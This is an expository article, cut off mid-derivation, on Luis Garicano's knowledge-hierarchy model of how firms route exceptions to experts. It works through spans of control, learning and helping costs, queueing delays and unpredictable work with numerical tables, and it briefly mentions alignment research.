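# Knowledge hierarchies: how experts handle exceptions, in firms and in AI alignment research

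## What is a knowledge hierarchy?

A knowledge hierarchy is an organisation in which people pass problems they cannot solve to others who know rarer or harder solutions. Juniors at the bottom do the work and meet each problem first. Experts in one or more layers above them answer the questions that juniors pass up. An exception is a problem that someone cannot solve and must pass up or drop. The economist Luis Garicano gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 2000, and economists have since used it to study wages, the growth of firms and international trade.

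Suppose a machine shop employs forty lathe operators, two foremen and one engineer. An operator notices that her parts have a rough finish. She has seen this many times, so she changes the worn cutting tool herself. Later that week the parts come out slightly too wide, although the tool is fresh. She rules out the few causes she knows and calls a foreman. He recognises a failing bearing, a fault he sees about once a month across the twenty machines he oversees and she might see once in two years. Then the shop takes an order in an unfamiliar alloy, and her lathe begins to shake at one particular speed. The foreman spends a quarter of an hour on the problem without finding an answer, then takes it to the engineer, who has studied vibration and tells them which speed to avoid.

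Teaching all forty operators about vibration would make little sense, since each would need the knowledge once in several years, if ever. One engineer who serves the whole shop needs it often enough to justify the training. But the engineer makes no parts while she answers questions, and the foreman lost a quarter of an hour on the shaking lathe even though he could not help.

### From the exception principle to a model

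Managers described this pattern long before economists modelled it. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor called it the "exception principle" in *Shop Management* (1911), which he first presented to a meeting of mechanical engineers in 1903. Taylor described the manager of a large business swamped by letters and reports, each of which he thinks he must initial. Under the exception principle, an assistant first reads condensed reports on every part of the business and marks departures from past averages or from the standard, both especially good and especially bad. The manager can review these in a few minutes and is then free to think about policy and "the character and fitness of the important men under him".

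Taylor's exceptions are entries in a report, and nobody at the bottom is waiting for an answer to them. He also wanted to move as much brain work as possible to a central planning department, so workers would need to know little. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, came closer to the modern idea in 1924. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011), a survey of how economists model limits on human attention and knowledge, quotes him saying that routine details never got up to him: "I work fairly hard, but it is on exceptions".

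The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), started instead with what the people at the bottom know and the people at the top do not. He was arguing against central economic planning. The knowledge an economy depends on, he wrote, "never exists in concentrated or integrated form". It is spread among people who know of an idle machine, a half-empty ship or a surplus of stock, and the statistics that reach a central office leave out such details. He therefore thought decisions should be left to the "man on the spot". That man also needs to know about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices tell him enough. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users use less of it without needing to know why.

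People can learn from a price that tin is scarce, but to fix a shaking lathe they need someone who knows about lathes. Hayek allowed that a well-chosen body of experts might be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, but he insisted that such knowledge was only a small part of what an economy needs. The knowledge hierarchy keeps his premise that no one person has all the knowledge, but people in it get what they lack by asking one another.

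In 1972, Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner formalised management by exception in team theory, the study of people who share a goal but see different information. As Garicano and Prat describe the model, workers act independently in normal times and call an emergency meeting, at a fixed cost, when one of them observes something abnormal. Team theory is good at comparing the benefits of such arrangements but explains little about their costs or why one person knows more than another. The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith, also writing in the 1970s, looked at the load that exceptions place on a hierarchy. Rules cover the situations that an organisation foresees, and its members refer the rest upward. The more uncertain the work, the more they refer, until their superiors cannot keep up. The organisation must then either reduce referrals or find ways to process more of them.

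Garicano treated what each person knows as something the organisation chooses. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a later survey of the models that grew out of his paper, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) describe the problem as deciding who knows what, whom they communicate with and how many people of each type the work requires. They borrow the economist Harold Demsetz's phrase "Direction substitutes for education", meaning that an organisation can spare most of its members from learning something if they can turn to someone who has learned it.

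Economists had other explanations of why firms have layers. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz's 1978 model, set out in Mookherjee's *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009), treats managers as monitors of effort. A supervisor divides her time equally among her subordinates, and the less time each one gets, the less likely the employer is to find out how long he worked. A worker who is caught loses pay for the missing hours. As the firm grows, the owner can no longer watch everyone closely enough, so he hires supervisors, who also need watching. Supervisors are identical to workers and know nothing useful about the work. Radner (1993), using a different model from the one above, assumed no shirking. His layers exist because a job such as adding up a long list of figures goes faster when several people each add a part and send on the subtotal. In the fastest arrangement, even the top manager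 handles some raw data instead of waiting idly for messages. Bolton and Dewatripont's *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994) lets people become quicker at absorbing one type of information by specialising in it, and looks for the network that minimises the costs of processing and communication. In these last two theories, every item has to travel through the network, at least in summary. In a knowledge hierarchy, most problems stay with the junior who meets them, and the others go up because somebody above may know what the junior does not. Garicano's experts, unlike Calvo and Wellisz's supervisors, would therefore have just as much to do if no worker ever shirked.

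### Problems, learning and help

In the model, each junior draws one problem at random per unit of working time, and the work is worth 1 if somebody solves the problem and 0 if nobody does. The index z ranks problems from most to least common, so the worn cutting tool has a low z and the vibration in the new alloy has a high z. The density f(z) measures how often problems around z come up, and it falls as z rises. The problem distribution F(z) is the share of all problems at or below z, which is also the share a person can solve once she has learned everything up to z. Rare problems need not be harder. In the basic model, learning to solve a rare problem takes exactly as much effort as learning to solve a common one, but the knowledge is used less often.

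The learning cost, c, is the cost of one more unit of z, so knowing everything up to z costs cz. The helping cost, h, is the expert time one question takes, as a fraction of the time a junior spends on one problem. If h is 0.1, ten questions take the expert as long as one problem takes the junior. For simplicity, Garicano and Prat assume that only the person who answers spends time on a question. She spends that time whether or not she knows the answer, because she has to understand the question to find out if she does.

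Finally, everyone has the same fixed amount of time, a constraint that Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg put at the centre of the theory. A person can reuse knowledge without wearing it out, but only within the hours she has. While an expert works on common problems that a junior could have learned to solve, her rarer knowledge goes unused, so juniors see every problem first.

Whether a hierarchy is needed also depends on whether people can tell from a problem who knows its solution, which may be called labelling. People with a toothache go straight to a dentist, and people with a lease to dispute go to a lawyer. Garicano and Prat note that in such cases a market of specialists often works without any organisation. A hierarchy is useful where the knowledge is tacit, meaning hard to write down or hand over, and problems are hard to sort beforehand. The operator cannot tell from the look of an oversized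 part whether she has a bearing problem or something more unusual. She tries what she knows, and if that fails, she learns that the problem needs to go to someone else.

### Working alone

Without anyone to ask, a person simply drops the problems she cannot solve. Economists call this case autarky, and it is the yardstick for every hierarchy. Her net output is the share of problems she solves minus what she spent on learning:

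F(z) − cz

If she extends her knowledge a little beyond z, she gains f(z) per unit learned and pays c. Common problems come first in the ordering, so the gain is largest at the start and shrinks from there. She goes on learning until

f(z) = c

and stops. Beyond that point problems are too rare to repay the effort. If even the most common problems come up too seldom, so that f(0) is below c, she learns nothing at all.

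The stopping point is easy to compute with an exponential distribution. Its density is f(z) = λe^(−λz), where λ is predictability, the degree to which problems concentrate on the common kinds. A higher λ means fewer rare problems, so it takes less knowledge to solve a given share of all problems. If λ = 1 and c = 0.2, the stopping rule becomes e^(−z) = 0.2, which gives z = ln 5, or about 1.61. The table compares this with stopping earlier or later.

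| Learns up to z | Share of problems solved, F(z) | Cost of learning, 0.2z | Net output | Gain from the next unit, f(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 2.00 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

She does best by learning to solve 80 per cent of her problems, which nets her about 0.48. Somebody who could solve every problem without having to learn anything would net 1. Of the 0.52 difference, 0.20 comes from the problems she drops and 0.32 from learning. She could learn enough to solve 95 per cent, but she would net less.

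In the exponential case, the outcome for a person working alone depends only on r = c/λ, the ratio of learning cost to predictability. She leaves a share r of her problems unsolved and nets 1 − r(1 + ln(1/r)), which is 0.80 at r = 0.05 and 0.15 at r = 0.5. Doubling the cost of learning lowers her net output as much as halving the predictability of the work.

Ten people who each work alone at r = 0.2 all learn the same material and all leave the same rarest fifth of their problems unsolved. If one of them learned some of the rarer material and answered questions from the other nine, those nine could learn less, but the group would lose her own production. The time she spends on each question determines whether this is worthwhile and how many people she can help.

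### What the model leaves out

The calculation rests on assumptions that few workplaces fully meet. One is that everyone knows how common each problem is before deciding what to learn. A shop with twenty years of repair records comes close, but people in a new line of work have to guess which problems will be common and may train for the wrong ones.

The model also assumes that every problem is new, so the foreman's diagnosis of the bearing doesn't save anyone a question later. In a real shop, the operator would remember it or the foreman would pin a note to the machine, and the exception would become routine.

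The model also assumes that juniors know when they have failed to solve a problem, and that they then ask for help. It leaves out cases like an operator who wrongly believes she has fixed her lathe, so she never calls the foreman and goes on making faulty parts.

The model also assumes that workers refer problems honestly. Nobody hides ignorance for fear of looking incompetent or passes a problem up just because it is tedious. Economists have studied such motives closely, but mostly in theories like Calvo and Wellisz's. Mookherjee wrote in 2009 that theories of costly information processing were still at a fairly early stage and that nobody had yet combined them with incentive problems. In 2011, Garicano and Prat reported some early attempts to do so.

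The knowledge hierarchy model is hard to apply to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is so young that juniors may meet few problems common enough to be worth learning to solve in advance. The experts they ask may not know the answers either, and each question still takes up the experts' time.

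## How is knowledge divided, and how many juniors can one expert help?

Garicano asked how a large group of people, free to divide work, learning and questions in any way, could get the most net output per head. He proved that the best arrangement always has four features, which Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg restate in their survey. First, people specialise in either producing or answering questions, and all producers have the same training. Second, no class of people learns what another class knows. Third, producers learn the most common problems and those who answer questions learn the exceptions, with the top layer learning the rarest. Fourth, each layer has fewer people than the one below it.

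To prove each feature, take an arrangement that lacks it and look for a change that leaves the group better off.

### Who learns what

Suppose two colleagues with the same training each spend half the week on their own problems and half answering questions. If one instead works on problems all week while the other answers questions all week, the group spends the same number of hours on each activity and solves as many problems. But the colleague who answers questions now sees only problems that others couldn't solve, so she never uses what they already know. She can skip that part of her training, so the group needs less training overall.

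Producers should also all learn the same things. The group does best to give every producer whichever training yields the most per producer, after subtracting the costs of the training and of the expert time those producers use.

This reasoning applies only when a group is large enough that its questions fill a full-time job. In a shop with one owner and two employees, the owner may get an hour of questions a day, and she should spend the other seven hours making parts.

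Overlapping knowledge is wasteful for much the same reason. An operator who can change a worn cutting tool never asks anyone about it. If her foreman learns to change one too, he spends effort learning something nobody will ask him about.

Juniors should learn the common problems because this leaves the expert fewer questions to answer. Suppose two faults are equally hard to learn, but fault A comes up in 5 problems out of 100 and fault B in 1 out of 100. If ten juniors know how to fix B and their expert knows how to fix A, the expert gets 50 questions while each junior works through 100 problems. If the juniors learn A and the expert learns B instead, everyone learns as much as before and the group solves the same problems, but the expert gets only 10 questions. If each question takes her 0.3 of the time a junior spends on a problem, the swap saves her as much time as a junior needs for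 12 problems, and she can use it to help more juniors. A swap like this saves time whenever someone lower down knows a rarer problem than someone higher up, including when both are experts, so the best arrangement leaves no such swap to make.

Juniors pass a share 1 − F(z₀) of their problems to experts, where z₀ is how far the juniors have learned. Each question takes a fraction h of an expert's time. Both numbers are below 1, so the group needs fewer experts than juniors. The next layer gets only the questions that the first experts could not answer, so it needs even fewer people. This narrowing depends on h being the same at every level, as Garicano assumed. If rare questions took ten times as long to understand, an organisation could need more people near the top than in the middle.

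*Coase Meets Bellman* (Kikuchi, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) derives the same pyramid from somewhat different assumptions. A layer that takes on a wider range of problems needs disproportionately more people, and passing problems up adds a percentage to the cost of dealing with them. Each layer learns to solve more problems until learning another would cost as much as passing it up. The percentages compound from one layer to the next, so higher layers take on fewer problems and employ fewer people. With the learning costs in the paper's illustration, raising the percentage from 10 to 20 increases the share of problems that the bottom layer handles from 38 to 60 per cent.

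The swap between A and B assumed that both took equally long to learn. Suppose instead that fault A comes up 6 times in 100 and takes three weeks to learn, while three other faults each come up 4 times in 100 and take a week to learn. A junior with three weeks for training can learn A and solve 6 problems in 100, or learn the other three and solve 12. She should leave A to the expert, even though it is the most common fault in the shop. In general, juniors should learn the problems that come up most often per week of training. If z is measured in learning time, f(z) is already this ratio, and the four results still hold.

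### The expert's time

An expert with n juniors gets n · (1 − F(z₀)) questions per unit of time. When answering them takes up all her time,

h · n · (1 − F(z₀)) = 1

and her span of control is

n = 1 / (h(1 − F(z₀)))

F(z₀) is the junior solve rate, p. If h is 0.1 and juniors solve 80 per cent of their problems, one expert can help 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 of them. If they solve 90 per cent, she can help 100, because each junior asks half as often. For beginners, going from 50 to 60 per cent raises the span only from 20 to 25.

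The expert's own knowledge does not appear in the formula. She spends the same time on a question whether or not she can answer it, so learning more lets her solve more of her juniors' problems but not help more juniors. She can help more juniors only if they learn more themselves or her answers take less time.

This gives organisations a reason to put their best juniors with their best experts. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg show this in a version where people differ in skill from the start and an expert can solve everything her juniors can. Suppose answering a question takes an expert a quarter of the time a junior spends on a problem. One expert can solve 90 per cent of all problems and another 70 per cent. Ten juniors can each solve 60 per cent alone, and eight others can each solve 50 per cent. Either group's questions would fill one expert's time. If the better expert helps the better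 juniors, the two teams solve 9 + 5.6 = 14.6 problems in the time a junior spends on one. If the experts swap teams, the total is 7.2 + 7 = 14.2. The better expert's extra knowledge is worth more in a larger team, and she has time to help a larger team only when its juniors are better and ask fewer questions each.

### The exponential case

So far we have taken juniors' knowledge as given. In the full problem, the organisation chooses it along with the experts' knowledge, the number of people in each layer and the number of layers. Garicano found an exact solution for the exponential distribution.

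The exponential distribution makes this possible because it has the same shape from any starting point. However much the juniors have learned, the problems they pass up thin out towards the rarer end at the same rate λ as the original problems. Each layer of experts therefore faces the same kind of choice, so every layer learns the same amount and the span is the same at every level.

For each junior, exceptions cost the organisation a total of X, made up of the cost of expert time and the lost value of any problems that nobody solves. Suppose the juniors learn a little more, and every expert layer learns as much as before but starts from slightly rarer problems. Each extra unit of learning costs a junior c and cuts the number of exceptions at every level by a proportion λ, which saves λX. Learning is at its best level when this saving equals c, so X = c/λ.

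Everyone in this version starts out identical, so juniors and experts must end up with the same net income y, or people would change jobs. A junior's problem is worth 1, and this has to cover her own training, the exceptions and her income. So

y = 1 − c/λ − c·z₀

The same reasoning applies to an expert. The questions she passes further up also cost c/λ, and on top of that the organisation pays for her training, c·z₁, and her income. Her s juniors contribute c/λ each to cover all this:

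s · c/λ = y + c·z₁ + c/λ

The expert's time constraint gives z₀ = ln(hs)/λ. For the next layer to be smaller by the same factor s, each expert must pass up one in every s questions she receives, so z₁ = ln(s)/λ. Once these go into the equation above, the logarithms of s cancel and leave

s = λ/c − ln h

Given s, juniors learn ln(hs)/λ, each layer of experts learns a further ln(s)/λ, and net output per head is 1 − (c/λ)(1 + ln(hs)).

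Take the values from the earlier example, λ = 1 and c = 0.2, and let h = 0.3. The span is 5 + 1.20 = 6.2. Juniors learn up to ln(0.3 × 6.2) = 0.62, which lets them solve 46 per cent of their problems, and they pass up the other 54 per cent. Each uses 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.16 of an expert's time. Output per head is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.68, against 0.48 for someone working alone. In an organisation of a thousand people, the layers look like this:

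| Layer | People | Learns problems from z = … to … | Share of all problems solved there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 839 | 0 to 0.62 | 46% |
| First experts | 135 | 0.62 to 2.45 | 45% |
| Second experts | 22 | 2.45 to 4.27 | 7% |
| Third experts | 3.5 | 4.27 to 6.10 | 1% |

Juniors earn 0.80 before training costs and experts 1.04. The difference only repays the experts for their longer training, since everybody nets 0.68.

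The formula for y also holds for a person working alone, who learns up to 1.61 and loses c/λ = 0.20 to problems she drops. The hierarchy's entire gain therefore comes from juniors learning 0.99 units less than she does, which at 0.2 per unit accounts for the 0.20 difference in output.

If h = 1, the span is 5, juniors learn as much as they would alone, and output is 0.48. Nobody gains from the hierarchy, because the expert spends as long on a question as a junior does on a problem. Garicano assumed that h is below 1 because an expert explains a solution and leaves the junior to carry it out. If h falls below about 0.14 in this example, the formula gives juniors a negative amount of knowledge. They then learn nothing and pass every problem up to the expert, and the span is 1/h.

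### How many layers are worth having

The solution above allows any number of layers. With an exponential distribution, another layer always helps, but the benefit shrinks fast. In the example, a single layer of experts yields 0.65 per head and achieves 87 per cent of the possible gain over working alone.

All this assumes that an expert can learn about rare vibrations without first learning to change a cutting tool. In many jobs she can't. Chen and Suen (2017), in *The Comparative Statics of Optimal Hierarchies*, use a version of Garicano's model in which knowledge is cumulative, so that each layer has to know everything the layers below it know and then something more. The swap argument no longer has anything to work on, because nobody can know the rare problems without the common ones. Juniors still learn the common problems and experts still deal with exceptions, but experts pay for a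 lot of training that they never use. Here is the same example (c = 0.2, h = 0.3, λ = 1) worked out both ways:

| Layers of experts | Span, experts learn only exceptions | Output per head | Span, experts learn everything below | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.48 | – | 0.48 |
| One | 7.1 | 0.650 | 6.7 | 0.631 |
| Two | 6.3 | 0.672 | 6.0 | 0.646 |
| No limit | 6.2 | 0.676 | – | – |

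Requiring experts to know everything the layers below them know reduces output only slightly with one layer of experts, but by more with each added layer, because people near the top have the most to relearn. The second layer adds 0.022 to output per head when experts learn only exceptions and about 0.014 when they learn everything. After two layers, only about 4 problems in 1,000 remain unsolved, and a third layer would have to relearn all the rest to work on them. Eventually the learning another layer requires outweighs the output it adds, so the number of layers stays small.

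In the exponential solution, an organisation of any size is a scaled copy of any other. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg point out that a corner shop would then use the same organisation as a large corporation, but only for a few minutes. To avoid this, Lorenzo Caliendo and Rossi-Hansberg required in 2012 that every firm in their model have exactly one person at the top, reasoning that a chief executive cannot easily be duplicated. Under this assumption, small firms do best with few layers and large ones with many.

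A growing firm can train its juniors further or add a layer between them and the expert. Suppose h is 0.3 and one expert helps 12 juniors, who must solve 72 per cent of their problems to leave her enough time. If the firm grows to 24 juniors and keeps its single expert, every junior has to learn to solve 86 per cent. If it also adds four foremen who can solve that same 86 per cent, the juniors need to solve only 44 per cent, and the firm trains four people to the higher level instead of 24. Caliendo and Rossi-Hansberg show that, in general, a firm that adds a layer lowers the knowledge and pay of everyone already below it, while one that grows without adding a layer raises both. Chen and Suen show that when a firm removes a layer, everybody who remains learns more, but nobody ends up knowing more than the person directly above them knew before.

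### Cheaper help and cheaper learning

Lowering either h or c raises output and widens the span, s = λ/c − ln h. Juniors learn ln(hs)/λ, so they learn less when h falls and more when c falls.

| | c | h | Juniors pass up | Span | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.3 | 54% | 6.2 | 0.68 |
| Cheaper help | 0.2 | 0.2 | 76% | 6.6 | 0.74 |
| Cheaper learning | 0.1 | 0.3 | 30% | 11.2 | 0.78 |

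If help takes less time, juniors learn less because they can more easily ask instead. In the table, each question takes a third less time, so the expert could help 9.3 juniors if they asked as often as before. But they now pass three problems in four up to her, which uses up nearly all the time she saved, so she helps 6.6.

If learning gets cheaper, everyone learns more, including the experts. Juniors ask about 30 per cent of their problems, down from 54, and the expert can help almost twice as many of them even though each question takes her as long as before. (More predictable work has the same effect, as it does for a person working alone.)

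Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg use this to separate two kinds of technology that people tend to lump together. A searchable database makes it easier to acquire knowledge, so workers decide more for themselves and firms need fewer layers. Email or a better phone line makes it easier to ask for help, so firms add layers and send more decisions up. The span of control widens in both cases, so an observer would have to look at what juniors can do by themselves to tell which had happened.

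When people differ in skill, reducing the time it takes an expert to help a junior also changes what people earn. Experts can run larger teams, and the best of them gain most because they apply their knowledge to the most juniors. Differences in pay between juniors shrink because the same few experts help nearly everyone. With small teams, a slightly better junior gets a much better expert and so produces much more. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this effect of larger teams "the shadow of superstars", and it most affects the people who only just miss becoming experts.

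### Waiting for an answer

An expert with exactly 1/(h(1 − p)) juniors needs all her time to answer their questions. That would work if questions came at even intervals and all took equally long. But juniors get stuck at random moments, so three questions may arrive in one hour and none in the next. She cannot use the empty hour to answer future questions, so she has no spare time to clear a queue when one builds up.

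The simplest formula for this, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* derives for a course on manufacturing systems, describes one person who deals with requests that arrive at random and take a random (exponentially distributed) time. If she is busy a share ρ of the time, there are on average ρ/(1 − ρ) requests with her or in the queue. A new request has to wait for all of these, and each takes one answering time on average. So the average wait before she starts on it is also

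ρ/(1 − ρ) answering times

If she is busy half the time, the wait is one answering time. If she is busy 90 per cent of the time, it is nine. In the example with h = 0.3 and juniors who pass up 54 per cent of their problems, an expert who keeps some time free can help ρ × 6.2 juniors:

| Expert's time taken up by questions | Juniors per expert | Average wait, in answering times | Average wait, in units of a junior's problem time |
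|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 19 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 6.2 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Raising the expert's workload from 80 to 95 per cent of capacity lets the expert help less than one more junior, but makes everybody wait almost five times as long. If a junior's problem takes a day, the wait before the expert starts answering grows from about a day to almost six.

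How much this matters depends on what juniors do while they wait. The formula assumes that they start on another problem and keep sending questions at the same rate, so the main loss is that some work is finished late. If juniors have to stop until they get an answer, the queue can never be longer than the number of juniors, but those in it produce nothing.

The waits also depend on how much answering times vary. Lecture slides from the University of Calgary give the general formula, known as the Pollaczek-Khinchin formula. For an expert who is busy 90 per cent of the time, the average wait is 4.5 times the mean answering time if every answer takes equally long, and 22.5 times the mean if the standard deviation of answering times is twice their mean. Experts' answering times probably vary a good deal, because they recognise some exceptions at once and spend all afternoon on others.

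Two experts with the same knowledge can shorten waits by taking questions from one shared queue instead of separate ones. If both are busy 90 per cent of the time, sharing cuts the average wait from 9 times the average answering time to about 4.3 times, because a question waits only while both are busy.

Waiting also affects how many layers an organisation should have. Beggs's *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001) looks at staff who differ in the range of tasks they can do. A hierarchy saves on wages because unskilled staff can handle most tasks, but a task that needs a specialist may have to queue at several layers before it reaches the right person. The best structure balances the wage savings against these delays. In Garicano's basic model, by contrast, a problem that goes through four layers takes more expert time than one that goes through two, but solving it is worth just as much.

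Chen, Chung and Chen (2019), in *Employee business at various levels of a hierarchy*, work out how to divide the slack between the layers. They look for the cheapest staffing that keeps the average time a case spends in the organisation at a given level. The answer is that the ratio of busy to idle time in each layer should be proportional to the square root of its pay. If staff at the bottom are busy 80 per cent of the time and specialists earn four times as much, the specialists should be busy about 89 per cent of the time. An idle hour costs more higher up, so the organisation keeps more of its slack at the bottom, and the cases that reach the top wait longest. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, that staff are less busy higher up, but this does not follow from its equations.)

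In Chen and Suen's extended model, the firm incurs a penalty every time a problem goes up a level, and the full penalty for all the levels if nobody solves it. As the penalty rises, the firm uses fewer layers and trains people at every level to solve more. It adds most to the knowledge of the lowest layers, because a problem that a junior solves avoids the delay at every level above her. In the example with one layer of experts who know everything their juniors know, a penalty worth a tenth of a solved problem raises the share of problems that juniors learn to solve from 50 to 60 per cent. The need for faster decisions therefore increases juniors' training, whereas making help easier to get reduces it. Chen and Suen suggest that this is why production workers in Japanese firms, which care a great deal about speed, deal with harder problems than their American counterparts.

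Juniors also lose time on problems they can't solve when nobody can tell in advance which ones are hard. In Garicano's model, a junior spends one unit of time on each problem and then knows whether she can solve it. *Learning and Hierarchies in Service Systems*, by Bimpikis and Markakis, studies call centres, hospitals and similar places where a junior has to work this out as she goes. In their model, juniors can finish easy tasks but never hard ones, and the only clue is how long a task has taken so far. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and the time these take is exponentially distributed with an average of one hour. If a junior has not finished after an hour, the chance that the task is easy has dropped to 27 per cent, and after two hours to 12 per cent, so at some point she should pass it on.

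Bimpikis and Markakis find that the best design is still a hierarchy. Every task starts with a junior, who passes it up if she has not finished within a set time. That limit depends on how quickly the time spent on a task reveals whether it is hard. Because the organisation cannot tell in advance which tasks are hard, it handles fewer tasks than it otherwise could, or needs more staff, with higher skills, to handle the same number. The loss is largest when a few easy tasks take extremely long, because even after hours of work a junior cannot rule out that she is about to finish.

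The loss can disappear when every task begins with the same preliminary work and that work takes about as long as the rest of the task. Juniors can then do only the preliminary work and pass every task to senior staff, as a nurse might take each patient's history and measurements before the doctor comes in.

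## What happens when most problems are exceptions?

A machine shop that makes the same part all year keeps seeing the same faults. A shop that builds prototypes to order gets a new shape every week, and often a new material, so few of its faults come up twice. In the exponential version of the model, the prototype shop has a lower predictability, λ. Suppose λ falls from 1 to 0.5, while the learning cost c stays at 0.2 and the helping cost h at 0.3. The share of problems that someone with knowledge up to z = 1 can solve then falls from 63 to 39 per cent.

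The closed-form solution gives a span of 0.5/0.2 − ln 0.3 = 2.5 + 1.2 = 3.7, down from 6.2. Juniors learn up to ln(0.3 × 3.7)/0.5 = 0.21, which lets them solve only 10 per cent of their problems. They pass up the other 90 per cent, compared with 54 per cent before. In an organisation of a thousand people, the layers change as follows (the table leaves out the handful of people above the third experts):

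| Layer | People, λ = 1 | Share of problems solved there | People, λ = 0.5 | Share of problems solved there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 839 | 46% | 730 | 10% |
| First experts | 135 | 45% | 197 | 66% |
| Second experts | 22 | 7% | 53 | 18% |
| Third experts | 3.5 | 1% | 14 | 5% |

Output per head falls from 0.68 to 0.56, almost entirely because 109 people who used to make parts now answer questions. Spending on training barely changes, from 0.16 to 0.17 per head, but the share spent on juniors falls from 64 to 18 per cent.

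A person working alone, by contrast, learns more than she did at λ = 1, up to 1.83 instead of 1.61, because rarer problems now make up more of her work. Even so, she solves only 60 per cent of her problems, down from 80, and her net output falls from 0.48 to 0.23. The hierarchy now produces 2.4 times as much per head as people working alone, up from 1.4 times. Unpredictable work hurts everyone, but it hurts people without experts more, because each of them has to learn solutions she will hardly ever use.

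### A floor under the span

The span at the bottom of the hierarchy, 1/(h(1 − p)), is smallest when juniors solve nothing themselves and ask about every problem. The junior solve rate, p, is then zero and the span is 1/h. At h = 0.3 that minimum is 3.3 juniors per expert, close to the prototype shop's 3.7.

With these costs, juniors learn nothing once λ drops to about 0.43. The closed-form solution doesn't apply below that point, so the last two rows of the next table come from solving the same problem with juniors' knowledge fixed at zero.

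| λ | Juniors pass up | Juniors per first expert | Output per head | Output working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 6.2 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 3.7 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 3.3 | 0.37 | 0 |

At λ = 0.2, people who work alone learn nothing and produce nothing, because even the most common problems come up too rarely to be worth learning for them. The hierarchy still produces a net 0.37 per person. Its juniors know nothing either, but they carry out solutions that an expert can explain in less than a third of the time the work takes. The floor applies only to the bottom layer. Each second expert serves about 2.1 first experts, because first experts now pass almost half of their questions up.

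As Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note, only the ratio c/λ matters here, as it does for a person working alone. If c doubles to 0.4 while λ stays at 1, juniors again pass up 90 per cent of their problems, the span is again 3.7 and output per head is again 0.56. So an observer who sees juniors asking more questions than before cannot tell from that alone whether their problems have become more varied or harder to learn.

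### Other meanings of complexity

In Garicano's model, then, juniors decide less for themselves as their work becomes less predictable, whereas in a 1994 model by the economist Susan Athey and co-authors, they get more discretion as work grows more complex. Which model is more plausible may depend on what happens when a junior has to manage without help. A lathe operator who doesn't know why her machine shakes will produce scrap. A shop assistant who is unsure how large a refund to offer can always name a figure, and her manager's figure might be only slightly better. If such cases multiply until the manager runs out of time, it makes sense to let the assistant decide more of them. Garicano's model treats an unsolved problem as worth nothing, so its juniors have no such fallback.

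Work can also become more complex without any single problem becoming rarer or harder. *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (2026) looks at an organisation whose centre has limited attention and must coordinate many tasks. It calls this horizontal complexity. In Garicano's model, complexity is vertical, meaning tasks can be ranked by difficulty. Greater horizontal complexity can make teams larger or smaller. Team size depends less on how much conditions vary overall than on how "jagged" they are, meaning how abruptly they change from one task to the next. Garicano's result that less predictable work narrows the span therefore holds for problems that people can pass up one at a time, but may fail when the difficulty is in fitting many pieces together.

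### When answers take longer

So far the expert has spent 0.3 times as long on each question as a junior spends on a problem, however unusual the question. Rare problems probably take her longer, since she may have to work out what is going on before she can give advice. The next table keeps λ at 0.5 and raises h, her time per question.

| Helping cost h | Juniors pass up | Juniors per first expert | Output per head | Gain over working alone |
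|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 3.7 | 0.56 | 139% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 3.0 | 0.36 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 2.6 | 0.26 | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 0.23 | 0% |

As help takes more time, juniors learn more and ask less. At h = 1 the hierarchy has no advantage left, just as at λ = 1.

Less predictable work increases the hierarchy's advantage over people working alone, while questions that take longer to answer reduce it. At λ = 1 and h = 0.3, the hierarchy produced 41 per cent more than people working alone. At λ = 0.5, it keeps at least that advantage as long as h stays below about 0.68. If the unusual questions take longer than that, the prototype shop gains less from its experts, relative to working alone, than the shop with steady work did.

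### Hard for juniors, or hard for everyone

In Garicano's (2000) *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, juniors learn "the most common or easiest problems" and experts deal with "the more exceptional or harder" ones. In a machine shop, the common problems are often also the easy ones. But a problem can be rare, meaning few people have bothered to learn its solution, or hard, meaning nobody has solved it yet. Lowering λ makes problems rarer without making any of them unsolvable. In the prototype shop, the first experts still answer 73 per cent of the questions they get, and the layers above them solve practically all the rest.

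If problems are hard for everyone, the junior solve rate, p, and the expert's answer rate, q, are both low. The expert might then do better to work on her own problems. Unlike the closed-form solution, the condition derived here takes what people know as fixed and allows only one layer of experts.

In one unit of time, the expert can answer 1/h questions and solves a share q of them. The juniors had already given up on these problems, so she adds

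q/h

solved problems. If she works on her own problems instead, she gets one fresh problem per unit of time. With probability p it is one that a junior could have solved, and she can solve it too. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p, it is one that would have stumped a junior, and she solves it with probability q. Her own work therefore yields

p + (1 − p)q

and helping is the better use of her time if

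q/h > p + (1 − p)q

or, solved for q,

q > ph/(1 − h(1 − p)).

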